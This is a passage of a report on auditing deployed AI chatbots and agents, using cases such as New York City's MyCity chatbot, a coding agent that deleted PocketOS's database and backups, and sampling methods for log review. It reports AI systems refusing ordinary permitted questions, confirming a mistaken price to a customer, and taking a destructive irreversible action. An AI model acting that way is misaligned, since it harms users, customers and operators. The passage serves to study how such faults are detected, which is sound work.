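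The city did review its logs. In July and August 2025, its chatbot received more than 2,200 questions, making it about half as busy as the charity's. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), which covers the wider MyCity project, reports that staff analysed 48 questions the chatbot should have been able to answer and found that it had failed to answer 23, including one asking who the mayor was. It is unclear how staff chose the 48, so the chatbot may have failed more or less often on other questions. Still, reading a few dozen was enough to show that it was refusing ordinary requests.

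The staff report for August recorded no inconsistent answers, but the Comptroller's auditors found some by asking the same thing twice. When they first asked about disposing of business waste, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but the second time it gave a detailed answer. Changing the word order in a question about summer camps turned a useless reply into a useful one, and typing "NYC" instead of "nyc" could do the same.

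Someone reading ordinary logs would rarely discover this, because each transcript contains either an answer or a refusal, with no sign that the next user might get the opposite. The charity's reviewer could resend a few of the month's questions to the live chatbot, several times each. If the chatbot answers a question half the time, asking it four times has an 87.5% chance of producing both an answer and a refusal.

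The city and the Comptroller also disagreed about how to summarise the same records.

| Measure | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, city's count | Prompts that staff listed as recorded | Over 95% |
| Accurate answers, Comptroller's count | All questions asked in August | 84.8–92.7% |
| Negative ratings, city's count | All responses | About 2.25% |
| Negative ratings, Comptroller's count | People who left a rating | 71% |

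The city's accuracy figure also left out answers that its staff had marked as having room for improvement. Neither figure for negative ratings measures how many users were dissatisfied. Only 70 people left a rating in two months, and annoyed users may have been more likely to leave one, though users who left none were not necessarily happy.

By the Comptroller's count, between four and eight questions in a random sample of 50 would not have received an accurate answer. A monthly audit would have quickly shown that inaccurate answers were common, but it would probably have missed the illegal advice about tips. Journalism mattered more than either kind of review. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), an aide to the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had seen the news coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible way to save money. The city took it down by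 4 February 2026, nearly two years after the first reports.

### Faults that a monthly audit reaches too late

Some faults begin outside the AI system. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a case at the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap. In 2026, the company emailed a customer that the price of a subscription would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typing error for 48. When the customer questioned the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed it, although it would have more than doubled the price per roll. The company suspended the agent.

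The agent's answer matched the email, so a reviewer would have had to check the actual price to see the error. Questions like this tend to arrive in the days after a mailing. If the charity sent a newsletter with a wrong benefit rate and 20 people asked the chatbot about it, the monthly sample would have a 39% chance of including any of those conversations, and the reviewer might not read them for weeks. Reading some conversations the day after each mailing would be more useful.

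Even a daily audit would have been too slow for PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single command. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the company's hosting provider, Railway, let the same command delete the backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also mentions significant data loss and disruption for the company's customers.

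A single log entry would have shown the whole failure, but the company didn't need the log to notice it because its service had stopped working. Reading the log afterwards could help staff work out what had happened but could not prevent the damage. Most of what is publicly known comes from the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. Information Age reports that he blamed "systemic failures" at firms that connect agents to important systems without checking that the connections are safe.

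A periodic check could still help if it covered what the AI system can do as well as what it has done. The charity's chatbot only answers questions, so it cannot delete anything. If the charity later wants it to update clients' records, someone should first confirm that it cannot erase them and that they are backed up somewhere it cannot reach.

### Why successful audits rarely become public

Users, journalists or other outsiders played a large part in exposing most of these faults. This doesn't show that internal reading seldom works, because the public record would look the same even if audits worked well. *AI Gone Wrong* (Mousicos, 2023), for example, keeps a running list of AI errors that have made the news. If a reviewer finds a bad answer and a colleague corrects the guidance page the next day, journalists are unlikely to report the error, so it wouldn't appear on such a list.

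Public cases cannot show what share of faults audits catch, because the proportions of audit-found and user-found faults that become public are unknown. As an invented example, suppose small services have 100 faults in a year, of which audits find 60 and users find 40. If a quarter of the faults that users find reach the press and organisations never publicise the ones they find themselves, there will be ten public cases, none involving an audit, even though audits found most of the faults.

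Public cases also over-represent newsworthy failures and leave out faults that nobody has noticed. A city chatbot that tells employers to take their workers' tips makes the news, but one that omits the savings limit from one in ten answers probably doesn't.

The quality of the evidence also varies. Anthropic and OpenAI published long technical accounts of their own failures, but they chose what to include and had reputations to protect. NEDA and Cass contradict each other about basic facts. A small organisation has no engineering blog and little reason to publish its mistakes.

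Organisations that read their logs often say so without publishing what they find. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, an official tells Canadian parliamentarians that staff check the previous day's chatbot responses every day. The Alaska court system keeps transcripts from its probate chatbot, AVA, which helps people deal with a dead relative's property. In *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the court system tells users that staff may review their conversations and that outside organisations may audit the answers and publish a report.

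AVA, the Alaska court system's chatbot, is one of the few small services whose manual checks are public in any detail, although the published findings predate its launch in January 2026. Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) describes how the team wrote 91 test questions, read every answer and had the developer correct the problems. Tests with human readers exposed faults that could have misled grieving families. For example, when someone asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, but the state has no law school. Partly because of such problems, a project planned for three months took well over a year, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026).

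Reading 91 answers took too long to repeat regularly, so the team cut the list to 16 questions, or 15 by the podcast's count. They chose a mixture of common questions, complicated ones and ones that AVA had previously got wrong. This makes the list good for checking whether a new model has brought back an old fault, but it cannot be used to estimate how often users receive a wrong answer. Even if the questions were a random sample of what users ask, 16 correct answers would put the upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 17%, compared with 3.2% for 91.

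The charity can collect better evidence about its own audits than these public cases provide. For each fault, staff could record every method that found it (audit, complaint or seeded test), not just the first. Suppose that in one year the audits find six faults and complaints reveal four, two of which the audits also found. Complaints then caught a third of the faults that the audits found. If they caught a third of all faults, there were about twelve in total, of which the charity knows about eight. This estimate assumes that the two methods find faults independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is quite true, and the real total would be higher if some faults are hard for both users and the reviewer to recognise.

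## How deployed AI is reviewed in practice

Few organisations publish the results of their own audits, so the best evidence about routine checking comes from surveys, official inspections and legal rules. Most of this evidence concerns hospitals, government bodies and software teams, which usually have more staff than the charity.

### No agreed schedule

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring live AI systems and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues reported in March 2026 that practitioners agree on the need for monitoring but have no settled methods. One attendee asked, "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" Others asked whether timing should depend on the calendar, on events such as a new model, or on both. They also had not settled how to divide the work between people and software. The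 charity therefore has no accepted standard for judging its 50 conversations a month.

Attendees also complained that it was often unclear what to measure and how to respond to an abnormal result. The charity can at least decide its responses in advance. For example, staff could run every seeded test the same day if one hand-over fails, and if the assistant gives two wrong answers about the same benefit, someone could check the guidance page it used.

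Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not test any form of audit. Staff took notes of anonymous remarks, so a difficulty in the report may have affected one attendee or fifty. The report is a useful guide to what practitioners find hard, but it offers no evidence on whether monthly reading works better than quarterly.

### People do most of the checking

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build AI agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They report that 74% of live systems rely on human evaluation. The survey covered 86 systems in use or on trial, but the 74% comes from the 31 respondents who answered this question, 23 of whom said that people checked the outputs. Even for a random sample of that size, the 95% interval would run from about 55% to 88%. The researchers recruited respondents through AI events, an online course and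 their own professional networks, so the sample was not random.

This survey also counts an engineer approving each action before the agent carries it out as human evaluation. That is a much stronger check than reading a few old transcripts, so the 74% figure does not show how many teams run anything like a lightweight audit. It also doesn't measure how many outputs people read, or how often.

Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and comparisons between versions. One team, whose agent handles insurance approvals, learned about some mistakes only when a patient's approval was late or money was lost. Some teams had an automated grader score its confidence in each output. Experts reviewed the low-scoring outputs and a random share of the rest, in case the grader had given a wrong output a high score.

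Hospitals provide much larger samples. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey that about half of American non-federal acute care hospitals answered. Of the hospitals that responded, 71% used predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of sepsis. Among those users, 58% said they evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after launch, and about another fifth did so for some or a few. Hardly any reported monitoring none, but 18% did not know. The hospital's chief information officer usually filled in the survey, so the hospitals that did not know may well have had no organised monitoring.

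| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Of these, monitor all or most models after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 53% |
| Medium | 80% | 61% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital group | 86% | 62% |

Whether a hospital belonged to a group made more difference than its size. This may be because a group can pay for one monitoring team to serve all its hospitals, but the percentages are not adjusted for other differences between the hospitals. Small charities could pool their reviews in a similar way. If five of them used the same chatbot with the same instructions and guidance, and each read 50 conversations without finding a failure, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 1.2% for the combined sample, instead of 5.8% for each charity alone.

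The hospitals described their own practices, and "monitoring" could mean a daily check or a yearly one. Predictive models are also easier to check than chatbots, because the hospital eventually learns whether the patient developed the predicted condition, such as sepsis. Generative AI has since spread quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals surveyed in 2025 used generative AI and 32% had a chatbot for patients. The paper covers adoption but not monitoring, so the national monitoring figures still describe a different technology from the charity's.

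### What small deployers must do by law

The European Union's AI Act applies most of its monitoring duties to high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. An organisation that deploys such a system must monitor it according to the supplier's instructions, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell the supplier about serious incidents. The rules set no sample size or audit interval. The charity's chatbot advises claimants but does not decide their claims, so it would probably fall outside the high-risk category even if the charity worked in the EU.

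New York City's Local Law 144 sets an audit interval for software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must complete a bias audit within the year before the employer uses the tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The department has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, and penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

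The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it passes 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. A tool that scored everyone at random would do well on this measure because it would treat all groups alike, even though its scores would be useless for judging who could do the job. The audits are also a year apart, so a fault that began at a random time would last six months on average before the next one, even if that audit were certain to find it.

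### What New York's first check missed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, a different office from the city comptroller that audited the MyCity project, published an audit of how DCWP enforces this law. DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies published the results.

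DCWP reviewed all 32 companies, so sampling error cannot explain what it missed. If all 17 violations were real and included the one DCWP had found, its reviewers recognised about 6% of them. The doctors who checked AI-drafted messages also did poorly, but they may have caught up to 35% of the errors. The 6% figure is rough because the Comptroller called the violations potential and DCWP has declined to investigate them all fully. DCWP also says there is no evidence of widespread non-compliance. DLA Piper, like Timko and Schmidt's firm, advises employers on this law, so both firms have some interest in making enforcement sound serious.

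The Comptroller blamed procedure for many of the misses. DCWP's reviewers had a formal workbook for these reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but they used neither when they judged possible violations. The charity could make the same mistake if it defined each failure carefully but its reviewer then judged conversations from memory.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published bias audits, so employers that ignored the law could not be selected. There may be many such employers. NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) describes a Cornell University study that found that only 18 of 391 companies complied, though some of the others may not have used software that the law covers.

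DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, but received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone line by posing as complainants, and operators sent 75% of their calls to the wrong place. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. These calls were in effect seeded tests of the complaints system, and they showed that a lack of complaints was weak evidence of compliance. The charity could run a similar test by having someone complain about the chatbot through the website and by phone, then checking whether the complaints reach the reviewer.

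DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and it declined to research why there were so few.

An organisation also has to know which AI systems it uses before it can audit them. City & State (2026) reported in August that New York City relies on its agencies to declare their own AI tools. An attendee at the NIST workshops raised the related problem of staff who use AI services on personal devices. For example, a charity could audit its chatbot every month but miss that a volunteer uses a free AI assistant to answer emails.

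### 180,000 safety reports and no mention of AI

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health service for veterans. *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 memorandum from the department's inspector general, reported that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Clinical staff could enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and copy the output into medical records.

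In June, the VA Office of Inspector General published a fuller account, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Staff had shared 135 prompts in an internal app, and 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes. But nobody could measure how widely staff used the tools for patient care, and medical records didn't show which text came from AI.

The inspectors searched the system in which staff report medical errors and near misses, and found no mention of AI. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. By the rule of three, no mentions in 180,000 reports would give an upper bound of one in 60,000 on how often staff mention AI in a report. This would not limit how often AI contributes to harm, because the form had no category for AI, and a manager who reports a wrong diagnosis may not know that a chat tool drafted the note behind it.

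Errors in such notes are common enough that the zero is unlikely to be an accurate measure of harm. The inspectors cite a study that found a fabrication rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical documentation. Of those fabrications, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Clinicians may correct many of these before they reach a record, but probably not all.

The charity has an advantage here because staff can use its log to identify every reply the chatbot wrote. It would lose that advantage if advisers copied the chatbot's answers into letters to clients without saying so. A short label in the case notes would let staff find those clients if an answer later proved wrong.

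VA leaders took a light approach because they saw the chat tools as similar to search engines and wanted staff to have them quickly. One said the official guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office did tell agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation, but it also requires continuing monitoring of high-impact AI, such as tools that inform a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The VA applied that rule to Ambient AI Scribe, a note-writing tool it was trialing, but not to the chat tools that staff were using for similar work.

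The inspectors rejected the comparison with search engines because a chat tool writes new text instead of pointing to existing pages. The health service accepted two of their three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third. It aims to add an AI category to its safety reports by April 2027.

### A review schedule for AI prescriptions

In a Utah pilot, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since 5 October 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

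If the physician found no errors among the first 100 patients, the upper confidence bound on the error rate would be 3%. After 500 patients with no errors found, it would be 0.6%. These figures assume that the physician reviews all 500 patients' prescriptions and recognises every error, that later patients resemble earlier ones, and that the AI stays much the same. The physician sees the AI's choice before judging it, as the doctors with AI-drafted messages did. If the physician, like those doctors, recognised only 35% of errors, the bounds would be about 8.4% and 1.7%. No reviewer could recognise a problem that appears after the review, such as a reaction to a cream the patient has not yet used.

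The first stage also lets the physician stop a bad prescription before a patient receives it. In the later stages, patients' protection depends on how quickly the physician finds a fault. If the weekly sample contained ten prescriptions, a fault affecting 1% of all prescriptions would take about ten weeks on average to appear in it. The clinic could limit the harm from missed errors by letting the AI choose only from a short list of low-risk treatments.

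The charity could use a similar schedule when it launches a chatbot or changes the model, but 500 conversations would arrive in about a week and take 42 hours to read. They might also not test the hand-over rule at all. If 0.2% of conversations mention self-harm, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 500 will. The charity would do better to relax checks on ordinary answers after a set number of conversations, and to relax checks on the hand-over rule only after a set number of successful hand-overs and varied seeded tests.

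### The case for light duties

The charity's audit takes about 50 hours a year. Reading every conversation would take about 2,000 hours a year, more than one full-time job, and the advisers who can recognise a wrong answer also see clients. A legal duty to check much more could lead a small charity to close a useful chatbot, or to fill in forms without reading the conversations carefully.

Larger organisations struggle too. Attendees at the NIST workshops described the cost of thorough monitoring as a barrier, and one said it would have to become cheaper to be practical unless companies were willing to pay more. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on AI in hospitals, concludes that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained staff to supervise AI continually. Rao and colleagues quote an attendee who warned that organisations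 without enough AI experts risk "blind spots and overconfidence". The charity is better placed than many in this respect because its reviewer mainly needs to know the benefits rules, which an experienced adviser already knows.

Privacy is another reason to read only a sample. People tell a benefits chatbot about their debts, illnesses and relationships, and reading 50 conversations exposes far less of this to a stranger than reading them all. An automated grader could cover the whole log, but the charity might have to send all those conversations to another company. Removing names helps, though Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can still identify someone. Removing details as well as names can make the audit worse, because a reviewer who cannot see a user's age, savings or household may be unable to tell whether the chatbot's answer was right.

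### When a clean audit gives false assurance

A light audit can do harm if managers treat a clean result as a reason to drop other checks. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these surveys or inspections tracked whether organisations became less careful after a clean audit. But the conditions for this harm are common. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that output could be good on average and still contain consequential errors. Trustees who read in an audit report that "96% of answers were accurate" cannot tell whether the other two answers in the sample of 50 contained a wrong phone number or told someone not to claim.

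People who check their own organisation may also have reasons to find few problems. At the NIST workshops, one attendee asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Even if the charity's reviewer is honest, they may judge leniently, particularly after several months without finding a problem.

In New York, finding one problem in 32 companies would have looked reassuring if the Comptroller hadn't repeated the check. The charity could do something similar on a small scale by asking an adviser from another charity to reread one month's 50 conversations each year, without seeing the first reviewer's judgements, which would take about four hours. If the first reviewer had found one failure, and the second found that one and three more that proved to be real, the first reviewer caught at most 25% of the failures in those conversations, and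 less if both reviewers missed others. The charity would then have to treat that reviewer's earlier clean audits as much weaker evidence.

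## How better sampling finds more in the same reading time

A reviewer who samples at random has a one in forty chance of reading any given conversation. The log often contains clues about which conversations are riskier, and a reviewer who uses them can find many more failures in the same four hours. But the charity may then get a less precise estimate of the overall failure rate, or be less likely to find unexpected failures.

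### Reading more of the risky conversations

Suppose ten of last month's 2,000 conversations contain a serious failure. A simple filter flags 100 conversations that mention self-harm, eviction or an appeal, and eight of the ten failures are among them. A random sample of 50 conversations has a 22% chance of including at least one failure. If the reviewer instead picks 30 flagged conversations and 20 unflagged ones, at random within each group, the chance rises to 95%. The probability that none of the eight flagged failures is among the 30 is 70/100 × 69/99 × ... × 63/93, or about 5%, and the 20 unflagged conversations barely change that.

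If all ten failures are of a kind the filter doesn't flag, such as a wrong rule for Guardian's Allowance, only the 20 unflagged readings can reveal one. The chance of finding one is then 10%, less than half the chance with a random sample.

| Conversations read | Chance of finding a failure if the filter flags 8 of the 10 | Chance if it flags none of them | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
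| 50 at random | 22% | 22% | 50 |
| 15 flagged, 35 unflagged | 75% | 17% | 39 |
| 30 flagged, 20 unflagged | 95% | 10% | 22 |
| 45 flagged, 5 unflagged | 99% | 3% | 6 |

Even a weak filter can help. If it flags only one of the ten failures, reading 30 flagged and 20 unflagged conversations gives a 36% chance of finding at least one. If it flagged conversations at random, the chance would be about 22%, the same as with no filter. The reviewer does worse only if failures are rarer among the flagged conversations than in the whole log. A charity that doesn't yet know what its filter misses could start with 15 flagged and 35 unflagged conversations, which more than triples the chance of finding the expected failures and lowers the chance of finding others by only five percentage points.

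These figures assume the reviewer recognises every failure. A reviewer who recognises half of them would have a 74% chance of finding at least one failure in 30 flagged and 20 unflagged conversations, compared with 12% in 50 random ones.

### Recovering the overall failure rate

Suppose the reviewer finds two failures among the 30 flagged conversations and none among the 20 unflagged ones. Because the reviewer deliberately read the riskiest conversations, applying the raw failure rate of 4% (two in 50) to the whole log would give 80 failures a month, which is far too high. To correct for this, the charity weights each reading by the number of conversations it represents. Each flagged reading represents 100/30, or 3.3 conversations, and each unflagged one represents 1,900/20, or 95. The estimate is therefore about seven failures, or 0.33% of the log.

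A single failure among the unflagged conversations read would add 95 to the estimated number of failures and raise the estimated rate from 0.33% to 5.1%. This sensitivity is why the effective sample size in the last column of the table falls so quickly. That column assumes the filter's flags are unrelated to the failure, and each value is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If the filter is as good as in the example, the weighted estimate will usually be closer to the truth than one from 50 random conversations. But finding no failures in 20 unflagged conversations doesn't show that the filter is good, because that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% among the 1,900 unflagged conversations. If the reviewer reads only flagged conversations, no weighting can give an overall rate.

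Pinterest, the image-sharing company, has used this approach every day for over a year to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company makes an item's chance of selection proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score. They add a small constant to the score so that every item can be selected, including new items without a score. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone.

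Pinterest also tested how far to favour risky items, using a simulated population and samples of 10,000. Multiplying each item's chance of selection by its risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the score's fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items then had most of the weight. Making the risk score less accurate widened the intervals by up to 63%, though the estimates stayed correct on average. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of these areas, so the charity can use the same method but its estimates will be less precise.

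### Letting an automated grader read everything

An automated grader can label all 2,000 conversations overnight, and the reviewer can then read some it flagged and some it did not. The unflagged ones are tempting to skip, especially when the grader flags none.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used software-generated conversations to test an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one set of 100, the system's automatic check found no failures, while human reviewers who read everything confirmed 23 distinct defects. The grader had flagged many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a possible bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the basket. But its form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The automatic check ignored the form anyway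 and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

The charity could make the same mistake with a grader that scores accuracy, tone and clarity but has no category for failed hand-overs, so the reviewer should read some of the grader's written comments as well as its scores.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* gives a practical way to measure what a grader misses. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to have people read 25 transcripts that the grader had flagged and 25 that it had not, then weighted the results as above. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, sensitivity was 93% for tasks that an agent could pass by guessing but only 25% for tasks with unclear answer formats. The human readers could see the grader's output, which may have inflated their agreement with it.

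Twenty-five unflagged conversations are too few to measure sensitivity in a service where failures are uncommon. Suppose the grader flags 100 of the charity's conversations. The reviewer reads 25 of them and confirms 10 failures, then reads 25 unflagged conversations and finds none. The flagged group contains about 40 failures, while the unflagged group could contain anywhere from none to about 215 (an upper confidence bound of 11%), so the grader's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 16% to 100%. The researchers calculate that a usable estimate requires around 100 confirmed failures, which means reading about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains a failure. At a failure rate of 2%, the charity's reviewer would have to read about 5,000.

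Measuring missed cases matters more as software passes more items without review. *PinSieve* (2026) describes an image-screening system that raised the share of items it passed automatically from 20% to 42%. Its developers still audit a sample of the passed items and weight the results to estimate how many bad ones got through.

### Correcting the grader's count

The share of conversations a grader flags can differ from the failure rate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed failures. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. The corrected failure rate is (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate), where sensitivity is the share of failed conversations that the grader flags and the false-alarm rate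 is the share of good conversations that it flags.

Suppose the grader flags 5% of the charity's conversations overall, and is known to flag 80% of failures and 3% of good conversations. The corrected failure rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 2.6%. The month's log would then contain about 52 failures, of which the grader would have flagged 42 and missed 10. The other 58 flags would be false alarms.

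This estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. A false-alarm rate of 2% instead of 3% would give a corrected failure rate of 3.8%, and a false-alarm rate of 4% would give 1.3%. To measure a 3% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, the reviewer would have to read about 1,100 good conversations. Pinterest usually reports its uncorrected figure. It applies the correction only when false alarms exceed about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader disagrees with people enough for the difference to look like a real trend. In the charity's example, false alarms make up more than half of the measured rate.

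*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak. If a grader flagged 30% of failures and 20% of good conversations, the formula would divide by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would become ten points in the failure rate. The correction also fails when a grader never flags anything because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the true rate can't be recovered from a flagged share of zero.

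Prediction-powered inference doesn't require a separate estimate of the grader's sensitivity. It takes the reviewer's failure rate in a random sample and uses the grader to adjust for whether that sample was unusually good or bad. Suppose the reviewer finds two failures in 50 conversations, or 4%. The grader flagged three of the same 50, or 6%, but only 5% of the whole log. The sample therefore seems slightly worse than the log, so the estimate falls to 4% + (5% − 6%), or 3%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that such an estimate is correct on average even if the grader is biased, because the same bias affects both of the grader's rates.

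The analyst can also multiply the adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1, so that a poor grader has less influence. With the grader in the earlier example (80% sensitivity and 3% false alarms), the full adjustment would make the estimate less precise than the reviewer's count alone, because false alarms add noise. A weight of about 0.4 would be best, which gives 3.6% instead of 3%. The 50 readings would then give about as much precision as 73 without the grader. This is a useful gain for almost no extra staff time, but it is much smaller than the 2,000 graded conversations might suggest. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that if the grader's labels are uninformative, an audit needs as many human labels as it would without a grader.

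*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of several methods designed to work with very few human labels. It estimates the failure rate and the grader's errors together, but limits those errors to a range that the human labels make plausible. For example, if the reviewer found two failures and the grader had flagged both, the method would consider only sensitivities between 50% and 96%. This limit can bias the result slightly, but it prevents a few unlucky labels from producing an absurd one. The basic version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that treated the grader's confident and unconfident answers separately reduced it by up to about 30%, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when human labels were scarcest.

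Using a model to label conversations can also increase the number of conversations required. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to label AI coding sessions as successes or failures, with about 82% accuracy. In their test for unknown kinds of failure, prediction-powered inference reduced the number of human labels needed by about 70% but required 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. The charity would need four and a half months to collect that many conversations, and the chatbot might change during that time.

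### What complaints add

The reviewer reads only one conversation in forty, but any user can complain. If one in ten people affected by a rare failure complained, and staff understood each complaint, about ten failures would occur on average before the first complaint, compared with forty before the monthly sample included one. Using both methods would reduce the average to about eight failures. Complaints reveal a rare failure sooner than the audit when more than 2.5% of affected users complain, or more than 1.25% if the reviewer recognises only half of the failures they read.

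For some failures, almost nobody will complain. Dobi and colleagues say user reports are incomplete partly because people don't report harmful content they were looking for. A benefits claimant who is wrongly told that she qualifies may also be pleased with the answer. Someone who mentions suicide and receives advice about housing costs may just close the window. At Pinterest, the number of confirmed reports was only weakly related to how often users saw violations, so a month with few complaints is weak evidence that a service has improved.

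The charity can use its random sample to estimate how many failures never lead to a complaint. If the reviewer finds 12 failures in 600 randomly chosen conversations over a year, the full 24,000 probably contained about 480. If 20 users complained about genuine failures that year, roughly one failure in 24 led to a complaint.

The overlap between the two methods also gives an estimate of how many kinds of fault both missed. The estimated total is the number found by the first method times the number found by the second, divided by the number found by both. In the earlier example, audits found six kinds of fault and complaints found four, with two in common, so the estimated total was about twelve, of which both methods missed about four. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

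Staff have to match kinds of fault rather than individual conversations, because with 20 complaints a year and a one in forty chance of sampling each conversation, an average of only half a conversation would appear in both sets. Even with kinds of fault, the numbers are so small that finding one shared fault instead of two would raise the estimated total from 12 to 24. The estimate will also be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to recognise, and too high if users and the reviewer each tend to notice faults the other cannot.

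### Grouping conversations by topic

A reviewer can also choose 50 conversations on different topics. A language model can give each conversation a short topic label, or software can group conversations with similar wording. If this produces 50 groups, the reviewer can read one conversation from each.

Suppose the guidance page on Carer's Allowance is out of date, and all 20 of the month's conversations about it contain the same wrong answer. A random sample of 50 has a 40% chance of including at least one. If Carer's Allowance has its own group, the reviewer is certain to read one. Sampling from each group is therefore good at finding faults that affect everyone who asks about an uncommon subject, including faults nobody has defined or written a filter for.

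Reading one conversation per topic does little to help find failures that occur equally often in every topic, and it can neglect the most popular topics. If 600 people ask about Universal Credit and the reviewer reads only one of those conversations, a failure that affects 10% of them will probably go unnoticed. To estimate an overall rate, the charity would also have to give that one reading a weight of 600. It would be better to choose most of the sample at random and use perhaps ten readings for topics that the random draw missed and conversations that fit no topic.

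There is little direct evidence on how well topic grouping works in small audits, but grouping a grader's comments exposed the main problem in the coffee-ordering agent. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 125 comments by keyword and found that 105 concerned order confirmation or similar safeguards, a pattern the grader's own categories had hidden.

### Estimating failures that happen once in 100,000

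Engineers call a system that works 99.999% of the time "five nines" reliable. By the rule of three, the charity would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure to show that its chatbot met this standard, and collecting them would take twelve and a half years. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make rare failures common during a test and then calculate their real frequency.

Many of these methods use importance sampling, which *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates on a very small model that writes children's stories. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that produces the rare output more often, then weights each output by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the alteration made a particular failure 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as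 one-thousandth of a failure.

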